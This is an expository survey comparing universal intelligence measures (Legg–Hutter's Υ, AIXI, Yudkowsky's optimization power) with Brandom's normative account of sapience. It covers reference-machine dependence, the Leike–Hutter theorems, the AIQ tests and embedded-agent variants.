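# Universal intelligence measures and normative definitions of general intelligence

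## What are these definitions of intelligence for?

A universal intelligence measure is a rule for placing any system at all, be it a person, a fly, a robot or a chess program, on a single scale of intelligence. Whoever proposes one has to define intelligence without leaning on anything peculiar to human beings, such as speech or schooling. A normative definition does a different job. It picks out a class of beings by what they answer for: a being that is intelligent in this sense makes claims, can get them wrong, and owes reasons when somebody asks for them. ("Normative" is the philosopher's word for whatever concerns correct and incorrect, as opposed to what merely happens.)

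*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter, sets out the best-known measure, which grew out of Hutter's earlier work on an idealised learning agent called AIXI. Yudkowsky writes on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted a definition to use in that discussion. In his blog post *Optimization* (13 September 2008), he proposed a way to gauge how strongly a process steers the world. The normative approach is older, starting with Kant and continuing with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). It is most detailed in the work of Robert Brandom, above all *Making It Explicit* (1994). Brandom's *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning* (2016), a collection of essays for general readers, is an easier introduction. Reza Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) applies the same approach to artificial general intelligence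 (AGI), a machine that could do anything people can do.

### The questions behind the definitions

An IQ score shows where a person falls relative to a population whose average is set at 100. This doesn't work for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and every technical advance changes the population. Choosing a few tasks as hallmarks of intelligence doesn't help either. Psychologists once chose memory and mental arithmetic, which are now trivial for any computer. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale for comparing systems with different senses, bodies and speeds.

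Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They chose ten that seemed to share a perspective, including Alfred Binet's "faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" and Robert Sternberg's skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. In all ten they found an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also found some notion of success, which implies a goal, and a stress on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. They condensed this into a one-sentence definition, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition omits reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and allow that other capacities, some of which no human has, could produce the same effect.

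Yudkowsky's *Optimization* starts from the observation that almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms of a Toyota Corolla would produce a car that runs. Even reshuffling only the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always leave it without air conditioning. A working car therefore needs an explanation, because something hit a very small target. *Optimization* is about whatever can do that. Yudkowsky calls these things "processes" to include natural selection, which has no mind, and the whole economy needed to build a nuclear power plant. The idea can be used to predict outcomes even when the steps are unpredictable. For example, a spectator cannot foresee the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but can predict with some confidence that it will win.

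Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from steering power. He defines intelligence as steering that uses little time, computation or material, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, although it has produced butterflies and engineers have not. A reader objected that a man who lost his limbs would then become less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose power, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he would have to be very intelligent. In an October 2008 follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power*, he shortened the definition to "efficient cross-domain optimization" and added in the comments that he did not equate intelligence with raw power in one arbitrary domain.

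Following Sellars, Brandom distinguishes sentience, the mere awareness that animals have, from sapience. He is not trying to measure anything, and "intelligence" is not his preferred word. Wanderer's *Parrots* notes that Brandom has several times introduced his view with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing. A human reporter who sees the same things makes the same noise. The parrot may be just as reliable, so accuracy cannot be the difference between them. Brandom's answer is that the reporter has sapience and the parrot lacks it. For this purpose, an artefact that reliably detects red belongs with the parrot, even though the parrot is alive and can feel.

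### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. An *agent* is whatever chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on and receives signals from. Some of these signals are *observations*, and another, the *reward*, is a number that represents how well the agent is doing. The agent's *goal* is to collect as much reward as it can.

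Legg and Hutter use reward in place of instructions, so they do not have to assume that every intelligent thing understands a language. Animal researchers use the same method. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat or a dog, so she feeds it when it does the right thing and lets it work out the rest. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get reward, but in a broader sense it can be anything, because the environment may reward winning at chess or solving a puzzle. Animal researchers know that a poor result with this method may mean that the animal could not do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

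Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two fifty-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero. With fair coins, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for either "none" or "two". If the coins are badly biased, a different guess is better, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch.

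Yudkowsky's definition requires only a *preference ordering*, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better, and no reward signal. The process need not represent this ranking internally. An observer may have to infer it from what the process does, and Yudkowsky thinks the inference is worthwhile only where it helps predict what happens next.

### Norms, reasons and claims

A *norm* is a standard that makes some ways of doing a thing correct and others incorrect. Chess has norms, and so does the use of the word "red". A *claim* is a move under such norms. By saying "That's red", the reporter commits herself to accepting that the thing is coloured and to not calling it green all over. If someone asks how she knows, she can answer that it is scarlet, which is a *reason* for calling it red. Brandom (2018) describes the content of a claim as what can "both serve as and stand in need of reasons".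 The parrot's squawk does neither for the parrot, because the bird draws no conclusion from it and can offer nothing in its support.

The notion of *responsibility* connects these. Brandom credits Kant with the idea that judgements and deliberate actions differ from other events because somebody is responsible for them, whatever mental process lies behind them. An iron pipe rusts when it is wet and not when it is dry, so it sorts its surroundings into two kinds reliably enough, but nobody would call it mistaken if it rusted on a dry day. A walker who takes the animal ahead for a dog and then sees that it is a fox has been mistaken, and she has to withdraw her first judgement because the two exclude each other. Brandom locates all this in a social practice he calls scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of what others have committed themselves to.

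Reward and responsibility can look alike because both make it possible to do badly, but the consequences differ. The coin player who guesses wrong gets no money, and nothing else follows within the game. The walker who got the animal wrong has to take back her claim and whatever she had concluded from it.

### Degree and standing

Universal intelligence and optimization power are both quantities, so it makes sense to ask how much of either a system has and whether next year's version will have more. The scale for universal intelligence has no point where intelligence begins. Legg and Hutter want it to run from very low levels to the superhuman and to cover both flies and learning algorithms.

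Brandom describes sapience as a *standing*, a position among others that brings powers and obligations. He compares it to legal majority. When a young person comes of age, she can sign a contract, take out a mortgage or start a business because the law now treats her signature as binding, though her brain need not have changed overnight. If she turns out to be a poor judge of mortgages, she is an imprudent adult, but still an adult. Similarly, the standing of sapience is not a score, even though a sapient being can reason well or badly and a child may grow into the standing over years of learning to talk.

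Negarestani applies the point to machines in a published conversation with Mackay about his book. They start from the "intelligent behaviours" that algorithms can already reproduce, such as problem solving and pattern recognition. Negarestani puts these at the bottom of a hierarchy and reserves the word "intelligence" for the top. He thinks having a mind is a qualitative matter that depends on how processes fit together. In his view, adding more learning algorithms does not by itself provide standards for appraising and revising what they produce. He does think a computational account of such a mind is possible in principle, though it would need several levels of description.

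### Achievement and answerability

The definitions also differ in what they judge a system by. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an unfeasibly large table. Most people hesitate to call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition judges what a system achieves, not how it works, so a machine that performs well across a great range of environments is intelligent even if it uses a giant table. They reply similarly to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a system that handles Chinese perfectly but understands none of it. They argue that the score will already reflect any difference understanding makes to performance, and they see no practical reason to worry about understanding if it makes no difference anywhere.

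To call a being rational in Brandom's sense is to judge what others can hold it to, which may be called its *answerability*. He is explicit that rational creatures need not usually have good reasons for what they do. They count as rational because the demand for reasons applies to them, even when they can't meet it. A careless witness with a bad memory is therefore still answerable, unlike a parrot that is always right. Taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons requires no particular level of success in the wider world, though someone who could never give a reason or draw a conclusion would hardly be taking part.

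Both sides define intelligence by what it does rather than by some inner essence, but they disagree over which activities count. Legg and Hutter set consciousness aside unless it affects performance, and Brandom's Kant sets aside "mind-stuff". Mackay, introducing Negarestani's book, stresses that it too defines intelligence by what it does. The contrast between degree and standing is also distinct from the contrast between achievement and answerability. A standing can rest on an achievement, as a marathon finisher's does, and answerability can come in degrees, since a guarantor may be answerable for a thousand dollars or for a million.

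### General intelligence as a premise

Arguments about the dangers of AI often use the phrase "general intelligence" in their premises, and the meaning of those premises depends on how the phrase is defined. Suppose someone argues that people will probably build machines with more general intelligence than their own, and that such machines could override human wishes. If "general intelligence" means success across many environments, the first premise is a forecast about performance, and results on a broad enough set of tasks are direct evidence about it. If it means sapience, the premise forecasts a machine that makes claims and answers for them, and winning at chess or in programming contests would not settle whether a machine had met that standard. The second premise raises the question of whether a powerful optimizer could be stopped under the first definition, and whether a being that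 owes reasons for its goals could be argued out of them under the second. An argument that uses one sense in the first premise and the other in the second is not valid.

Yudkowsky anticipated the dispute over the word "intelligence" and tried to avoid it. In *Optimization* he wrote that the concept of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. A machine that wiped out the human race would do the same harm even if someone called it mechanical and "not really intelligent". A follower of Brandom can accept all of this and still ask whether the rest of the argument, particularly the part about which goals such a machine would have and keep, needs the richer sense of the word.

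## How does the Legg–Hutter measure score an agent, and how fixed is its ranking?

Anyone who takes general intelligence to be success in many environments has to decide which environments count, how to measure success in each, and how to combine the results. Legg and Hutter make all three decisions in one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, and the sum runs over every environment in the class. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

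### The parts of the formula

The agent and the environment take turns, and the record of observations, rewards and actions is the *history*. Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. An environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. Even a person pressing keys or an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e counts as an agent.

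Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. The usual solution is to discount future rewards by a fixed factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so the agent has little reason to look more than 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject discounting because any such horizon is too short for some task, and because each choice of factor would give a different definition of intelligence. Instead, they admit only environments whose rewards can never add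 up to more than 1, so V(π, μ) is always between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter formalize the "wide range of environments" in their informal definition as the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance. No program can predict a fair coin, but a very short one can output a probability of one half for each side. The restriction excludes environments that have no finite description, in which nobody could test an agent anyway. Legg and Hutter add that known physics doesn't require any such environment.

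There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a grader would mark that answer wrong.

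Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen *reference machine*, a computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth and one of 20 bits about a millionth.

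An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy, as when an intricate world gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want to credit agents for sensible inference, even where it fails. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, giving the player the note for a yes and keeping it for a no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive. The sensible player still does better on average, because a rule with a special exception at round thirteen takes longer to describe than a rule without one and so gets less weight.

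No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, not a test. Mathematicians likewise define random sequences even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter illustrate how the measure behaves by ranking a series of agents, using argument rather than calculation. The lowest is an agent that acts at random. It gets some reward in environments where reward doesn't depend on its actions, but it scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity.

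Deep Blue plays chess superbly but gets a very low score. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight in the sum, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

A very simple learner outranks Deep Blue. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Such a table can exploit some structure in nearly every environment, including many of the simplest and most heavily weighted ones, where Deep Blue would fail.

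Legg and Hutter show a limitation of the table learner with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In round k the agent earns a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one, and otherwise nothing. The best policy is to alternate. The table learner cannot discover this, because it records how much reward followed "up" but not how much followed "up after down". An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, as well as anything the simpler agent could learn, so in general it scores higher.

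Memory alone does not help in their second environment, a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4) in round k. An agent that climbs earns nothing that round, but it slides down in the next round and earns 2^(−k), where k is the round of the slide. Resting in rounds 1 and 2 earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, unless a random move sends it up the ladder. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb, so it outranks the agent with two rounds of memory and no foresight.

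AIXI ranks highest under Υ. It starts by giving every computable environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)) and adjusts these weights according to how well each environment accounts for the history so far. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI's first place is not an independent finding.

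The ranking of the simpler learners is persuasive because each can do everything the one before it could, and more. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to tell which of two would score higher. They also don't know where humans would rank. People would exploit simple patterns, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might score as well as people or better.

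### Changing the reference machine

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns full reward in the third and almost nothing elsewhere, while a generalist does fairly well in the first two. Switching to another reference machine changes the complexities to 2, 3 and 1 bits, respectively.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
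|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | | |
| Weights on the first machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.20 | 0.4875 |
| Weights on the second machine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.5375 | 0.375 |

The order flips, although both agents earn the same reward in each environment as before. The generalist is ahead by 0.5 in each of the first two environments and behind by 0.7 in the third, so the specialist scores higher whenever the third environment's weight is more than five sevenths of the other two weights combined.

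Kolmogorov complexity has some protection against this. By the *invariance theorem*, switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is millions of bits. In Υ, however, complexity is an exponent. Complexities in the example change by at most two bits, but that can change a weight fourfold. If the imitating program is 100 bits long, a weight could change by a factor of 2^100. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, a bound that loose guarantees nothing about their order.

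Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested using only simple machines and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also thought their ranking of agents was fairly insensitive to natural choices of machine.

### Leike and Hutter's theorems

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how little the mathematics guarantees. It uses a slightly larger class of environments and discounts rewards instead of capping their total. A *universal prior* is any assignment of weights that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Averaging the environments with these weights produces a *universal mixture*, written ξ. An agent's score is its expected reward in that mixture, and AIXI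 is whichever *policy* (a rule that fixes one action for each history) scores highest. Each reference machine yields such a mixture, so changing the machine replaces ξ with another mixture, ξ′.

Their central theorem concerns what they call the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's action is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with π and leaves π with an expected future reward above ε under ξ.

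In the proof, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. They give this environment a weight of one half and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, everything it sees is equally likely in both, so its belief in the penalty never weakens. Departing from π has an expected value below ε and following it has a value above ε, so the agent keeps following π and never learns that the penalty isn't real. In one of their examples, π is a policy for predicting bits that gets every third bit right. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior sticks to this policy and gets a third of the available reward, although it would get half by guessing at random.

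A second theorem covers agents with a finite lifetime, for which rewards after some step m don't count. For such agents, there is a universal mixture in which every policy is optimal. The machine scrambles the agent's first m actions with m random bits, so the agent's actions don't affect its reward on average.

Leike and Hutter then draw the consequences for scores:

- For any ξ and any ε above zero there is a ξ′ such that the AIXI built on ξ′ scores within ε of the lowest possible score according to ξ.
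- For any AIXI built on ξ and any ε above zero there is a ξ′ according to which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy and any ε above zero there is a ξ′ according to which that policy scores within ε of the best possible score.

"Do nothing" is a computable policy, so on a suitable reference machine it is almost as intelligent as anything can be.

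Leike and Hutter also examined an older claim that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They proved that this is true of every policy, because one can always construct an environment that rewards exactly the choice by which a policy differs from a given rival. A universal prior can also put nearly all its weight on a single environment, so no strict ranking of two policies holds under every universal prior. Whenever one policy scores higher than another, the lower-ranked policy does better in some environment, and a universal prior that gives this environment enough weight will reverse the order.

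Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. One could instead admit only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine. That leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it can still admit dogmatic machines. The dogmatic machine with ε set at 0.001 needs a translation program of no more than 10 bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, which is short if the policy is "do nothing".

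The choice of reference machine matters more for an agent that acts than for a system that only predicts. A system that only predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of machine causes a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI has to start collecting reward early, so it may never try the actions that would correct its initial bias. It learns to predict the outcomes of its own policy, but not those of the policies it leaves untried. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more and, on average over time, approaches optimal performance on any reference machine. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

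### A test that a computer can run

The theorems show what can happen with some reference machine, but not what happens with an ordinary one. The best evidence on ordinary reference machines comes from *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), in which Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness avoid computing complexity by generating environment programs at random. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so sampling favors short programs and provides the Occam weighting automatically. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. They chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also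 replaced the cap on total reward with fixed-length episodes and rewards between −100 and +100. One bit in each program determines whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

They tested six kinds of agent. Random chooses actions at random, and Freq tracks the average reward of each action but ignores what it observes. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of a standard algorithm that learns how good each action is in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate, and MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for those of MC-AIXI, which takes much more computing. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order listed here, from Random to MC-AIXI, as would be expected.

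The agreement was not complete. In shorter episodes every learner's score fell, and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking while the others kept their order, apparently because its elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. This suggests that small changes to BF matter little, but it is weaker evidence about machines of a different kind. Legg and Veness themselves count it as a single data point, though they are encouraged that BF was the first machine they tried.

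They also say that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They add that a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would bring the weights closer to the problems agents meet in reality. Choosing a machine therefore partly means choosing which world an agent should be good at. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth outperform AIXI on Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive more safely than AIXI, but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

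### No Free Lunch and Occam's razor

A more sweeping objection rests on David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem. If all possible problems count equally, every method performs equally well on average, because its gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. Bruce Edmonds concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because their measure doesn't weight environments equally. An agent that exploits simple patterns gains more in the heavily weighted environments than it loses in the others.

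The reply is correct, but it makes the whole ranking depend on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that, for agents with finite lifetimes, all policies tie on their scrambling machine, just as they do when all problems count equally, even though the machine also favours short programs. An Occam weighting therefore rules out the tie only if the reference machine is suitable.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to Occam's razor itself. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but they find "simplicity" vague, since people differ greatly in what they call simple. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science finds simplicity and complexity together, as when particles make up planets and individuals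 make up nations. They grant that machine learning has good practical reasons to prefer simple models, such as less computation and better predictions on new data, but these reasons do not require the truth to be simple.

The charge of vagueness applies to the choice of reference machine, but not to Kolmogorov complexity itself, which is exact once that machine is fixed. The charge about likelihood is harder to answer. Weights with a finite total over infinitely many environments must be small for nearly all of them, and only finitely many environments are simpler than any given level, so the weights must eventually shrink as complexity grows. This does not show that they should halve with every added bit of complexity, or that the simplest environments resemble ours.

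Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which first discards every *dominated* option, meaning one that some alternative matches in all possible circumstances and beats in at least one. Applied to all computable environments, this step discards nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal there, as Leike and Hutter proved. Worst-case performance doesn't separate the policies either, because the class includes an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does. Ranking policies across so large a class therefore requires weights or some other substantive assumption, so anyone who rejects all such assumptions has to consider a smaller class.

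### Programs, interpreters and bodies

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the dependence on a reference machine results from a deeper mistake, which is treating intelligence as a property of a program alone. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) represents an agent's program as f1, the interpreter that runs it as f2, and the body and surroundings in which it acts as f3. Success depends on the whole system, f3(f2(f1)). The same program can do well with one interpreter and badly with another, so he argues that a claim about the program's intelligence by itself has no objective content. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he compares the usual picture of a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

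This is a fair criticism of claims about software, but it affects Υ less directly. Legg and Hutter's agent is a rule from histories to actions, so a program that behaves differently on a different chip counts as a different agent. The reference machine determines the weights of environments and AIXI's initial beliefs, but unlike a chip, it does not execute the agent's decisions. Bennett has a stronger case about the boundary between agent and environment, which the measure takes as given.

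Bennett's alternative treats cognition as part of the environment and replaces simplicity with *weakness*. Among the rules that fit the known examples of a task, a learner should choose the weakest, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Bennett proves that this choice gives the best chance of generalising, and reports experiments in which weak rules generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary for describing tasks and counts all tasks in that vocabulary as equally likely. He defends the equal weights by arguing that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. However, the weighting still depends on the vocabulary, because a different vocabulary would make a different set of tasks equally likely.

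### Agents inside their environments

AIXI acts on its environment from outside, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. A real machine, by contrast, runs on hardware that its surroundings can damage or alter.

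The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards, as parts of one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn an almost trivial environment. In this environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it never falls below a fixed positive level. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick such a sequence itself. A partial remedy is to rescale joint AIXI's beliefs, which leave some probability unassigned, so that the probabilities of all possible next symbols add up to 1. The agent then learns any deterministic environment, but whether this extends to environments involving chance is an open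 problem.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that allows an agent's possible environments to include other agents as powerful as itself. A known procedure approximates reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs, although the theory still assumes unlimited computation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, builds on this work. Its agents hold beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which contains the agent as well as its surroundings, and they start from an Occam prior over all computable universes. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, because the same code can describe all of them. The prior favours shorter descriptions, so it leads an agent to expect that others like it will act as it does. The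 choice of reference machine still matters, because the length of a description depends on it.

The difference is clearest in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of one agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two cooperators get 0.6 each, two defectors get 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while its partner gets nothing. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because defecting yields more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate, and both copies will be better off.

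When each agent plays against its own copy, the cooperator earns three times as much as the defector. Υ cannot measure this advantage because it tests every agent in the same environments. If the partner's choice is fixed, the defector earns 1 to the cooperator's 0.6 when the partner cooperates, and 0.2 to the cooperator's 0 when the partner defects. The defector therefore scores higher across these environments, however they are weighted.

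## What does optimization power measure?

Legg and Hutter score an agent by its performance across every computable environment. Yudkowsky starts from a single outcome and considers how many of the other possible outcomes would have been at least as good. Optimization power measures how few there are. If there are very few, something probably steered events towards the outcome that occurred.

### Counting the better outcomes

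The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering over them. If x is the outcome that came about, its score is:

OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of possible outcomes)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight (one in four) are at least that good. A score of 20 bits means a target of about one in a million. Scores for independent problems add, so solving an 8-bit problem and an unrelated 3-bit problem scores 11 bits.

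Reaching the fourth-best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes scores 8 bits, because four outcomes are at least that good, or one in 256. Suppose someone then splits each of those four into 256 variants that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, and leaves the other 1,020 unchanged. The list now has 2,044 outcomes, of which 1,024 are at least as good as the one reached, so the same result scores about 1 bit.

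The score therefore depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities. Yudkowsky allowed for this by requiring a *measure*, a rule that gives every region of outcomes a size, with plain counting as the simplest case. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, use probabilities instead. Their version needs a default distribution p, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action:

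OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x), with the probability calculated under p

If the original 1,024 outcomes were equally likely under p, the 256 variants of an outcome share its probability, and the score stays at 8 bits. This fixes the splitting problem, but calculating the score now requires knowing what would have happened without the optimizer.

### Natural selection and falling planets

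Neither formula requires an optimizer to have a mind. For natural selection, the ordering is roughly how well organisms reproduce, and almost no arrangement of a rabbit's atoms would reproduce at all. When Yudkowsky explains this to general audiences, someone usually objects that creationists argue the same way. He replies in *Optimization* that creationists are right that shaking atoms in a box would never produce a rabbit, but that they overlook natural selection, which keeps useful chance mutations and accumulates them over billions of years. Natural selection has no foresight, but it qualifies as an optimizer because of the outcomes it reaches.

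Yudkowsky counts evolution as optimization only when a population can improve by some consistent ranking. Sometimes one variant of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first. A population in this loop is not improving by any consistent ranking, so he does not count the loop as optimization.

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* wondered whether the definition is too broad. Under the principle of least action in physics, a moving body takes the path that minimises a certain quantity (strictly, a path where small changes make no difference to that quantity). A planet follows this path out of infinitely many, which seems to give it infinitely many bits of optimization power. A possible answer draws on Yudkowsky's view, in the same post, that it makes sense to speak of goals only when no better description leaves them out. If a coin always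 lands heads, nobody needs to say that it "wants" to. The equations of motion predict a planet's path step by step, so attributing a goal to the planet adds nothing. Attributing a goal to Deep Blue does help a human spectator, who can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

This test depends on the observer, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict what people do by modeling their brains mechanically, without needing to consider their goals.

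### Preferences and baselines

In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that any behaviour might count as optimizing some preference. Suppose thirty coin flips produce an irregular string of heads and tails. If some mind wanted exactly that string, it has achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky replied that attributing a preference is worthwhile when stating it makes the whole description of events shorter. Specifying the string takes about 30 bits, so attributing a preference for it saves nothing, whereas "Deep Blue tries to win" takes only a few words and lets us predict the results of many games.

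Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter compared this to a familiar mistake with p-values. If any optimizer in the area would manage at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Judging whether a score is evidence of an optimizer therefore requires some idea of how strong optimizers tend to be.

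The preference ordering also determines what counts as order. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty from something people care about, but by the second law of thermodynamics this must create disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. He argues that if people cared about every photon as much as they do about the switch, the second law would rule out optimization.

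The baseline is the harder requirement to meet. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this by making tacos less likely in the desert. But deciding how much less likely requires already knowing what makes some things harder to bring about than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to capture.

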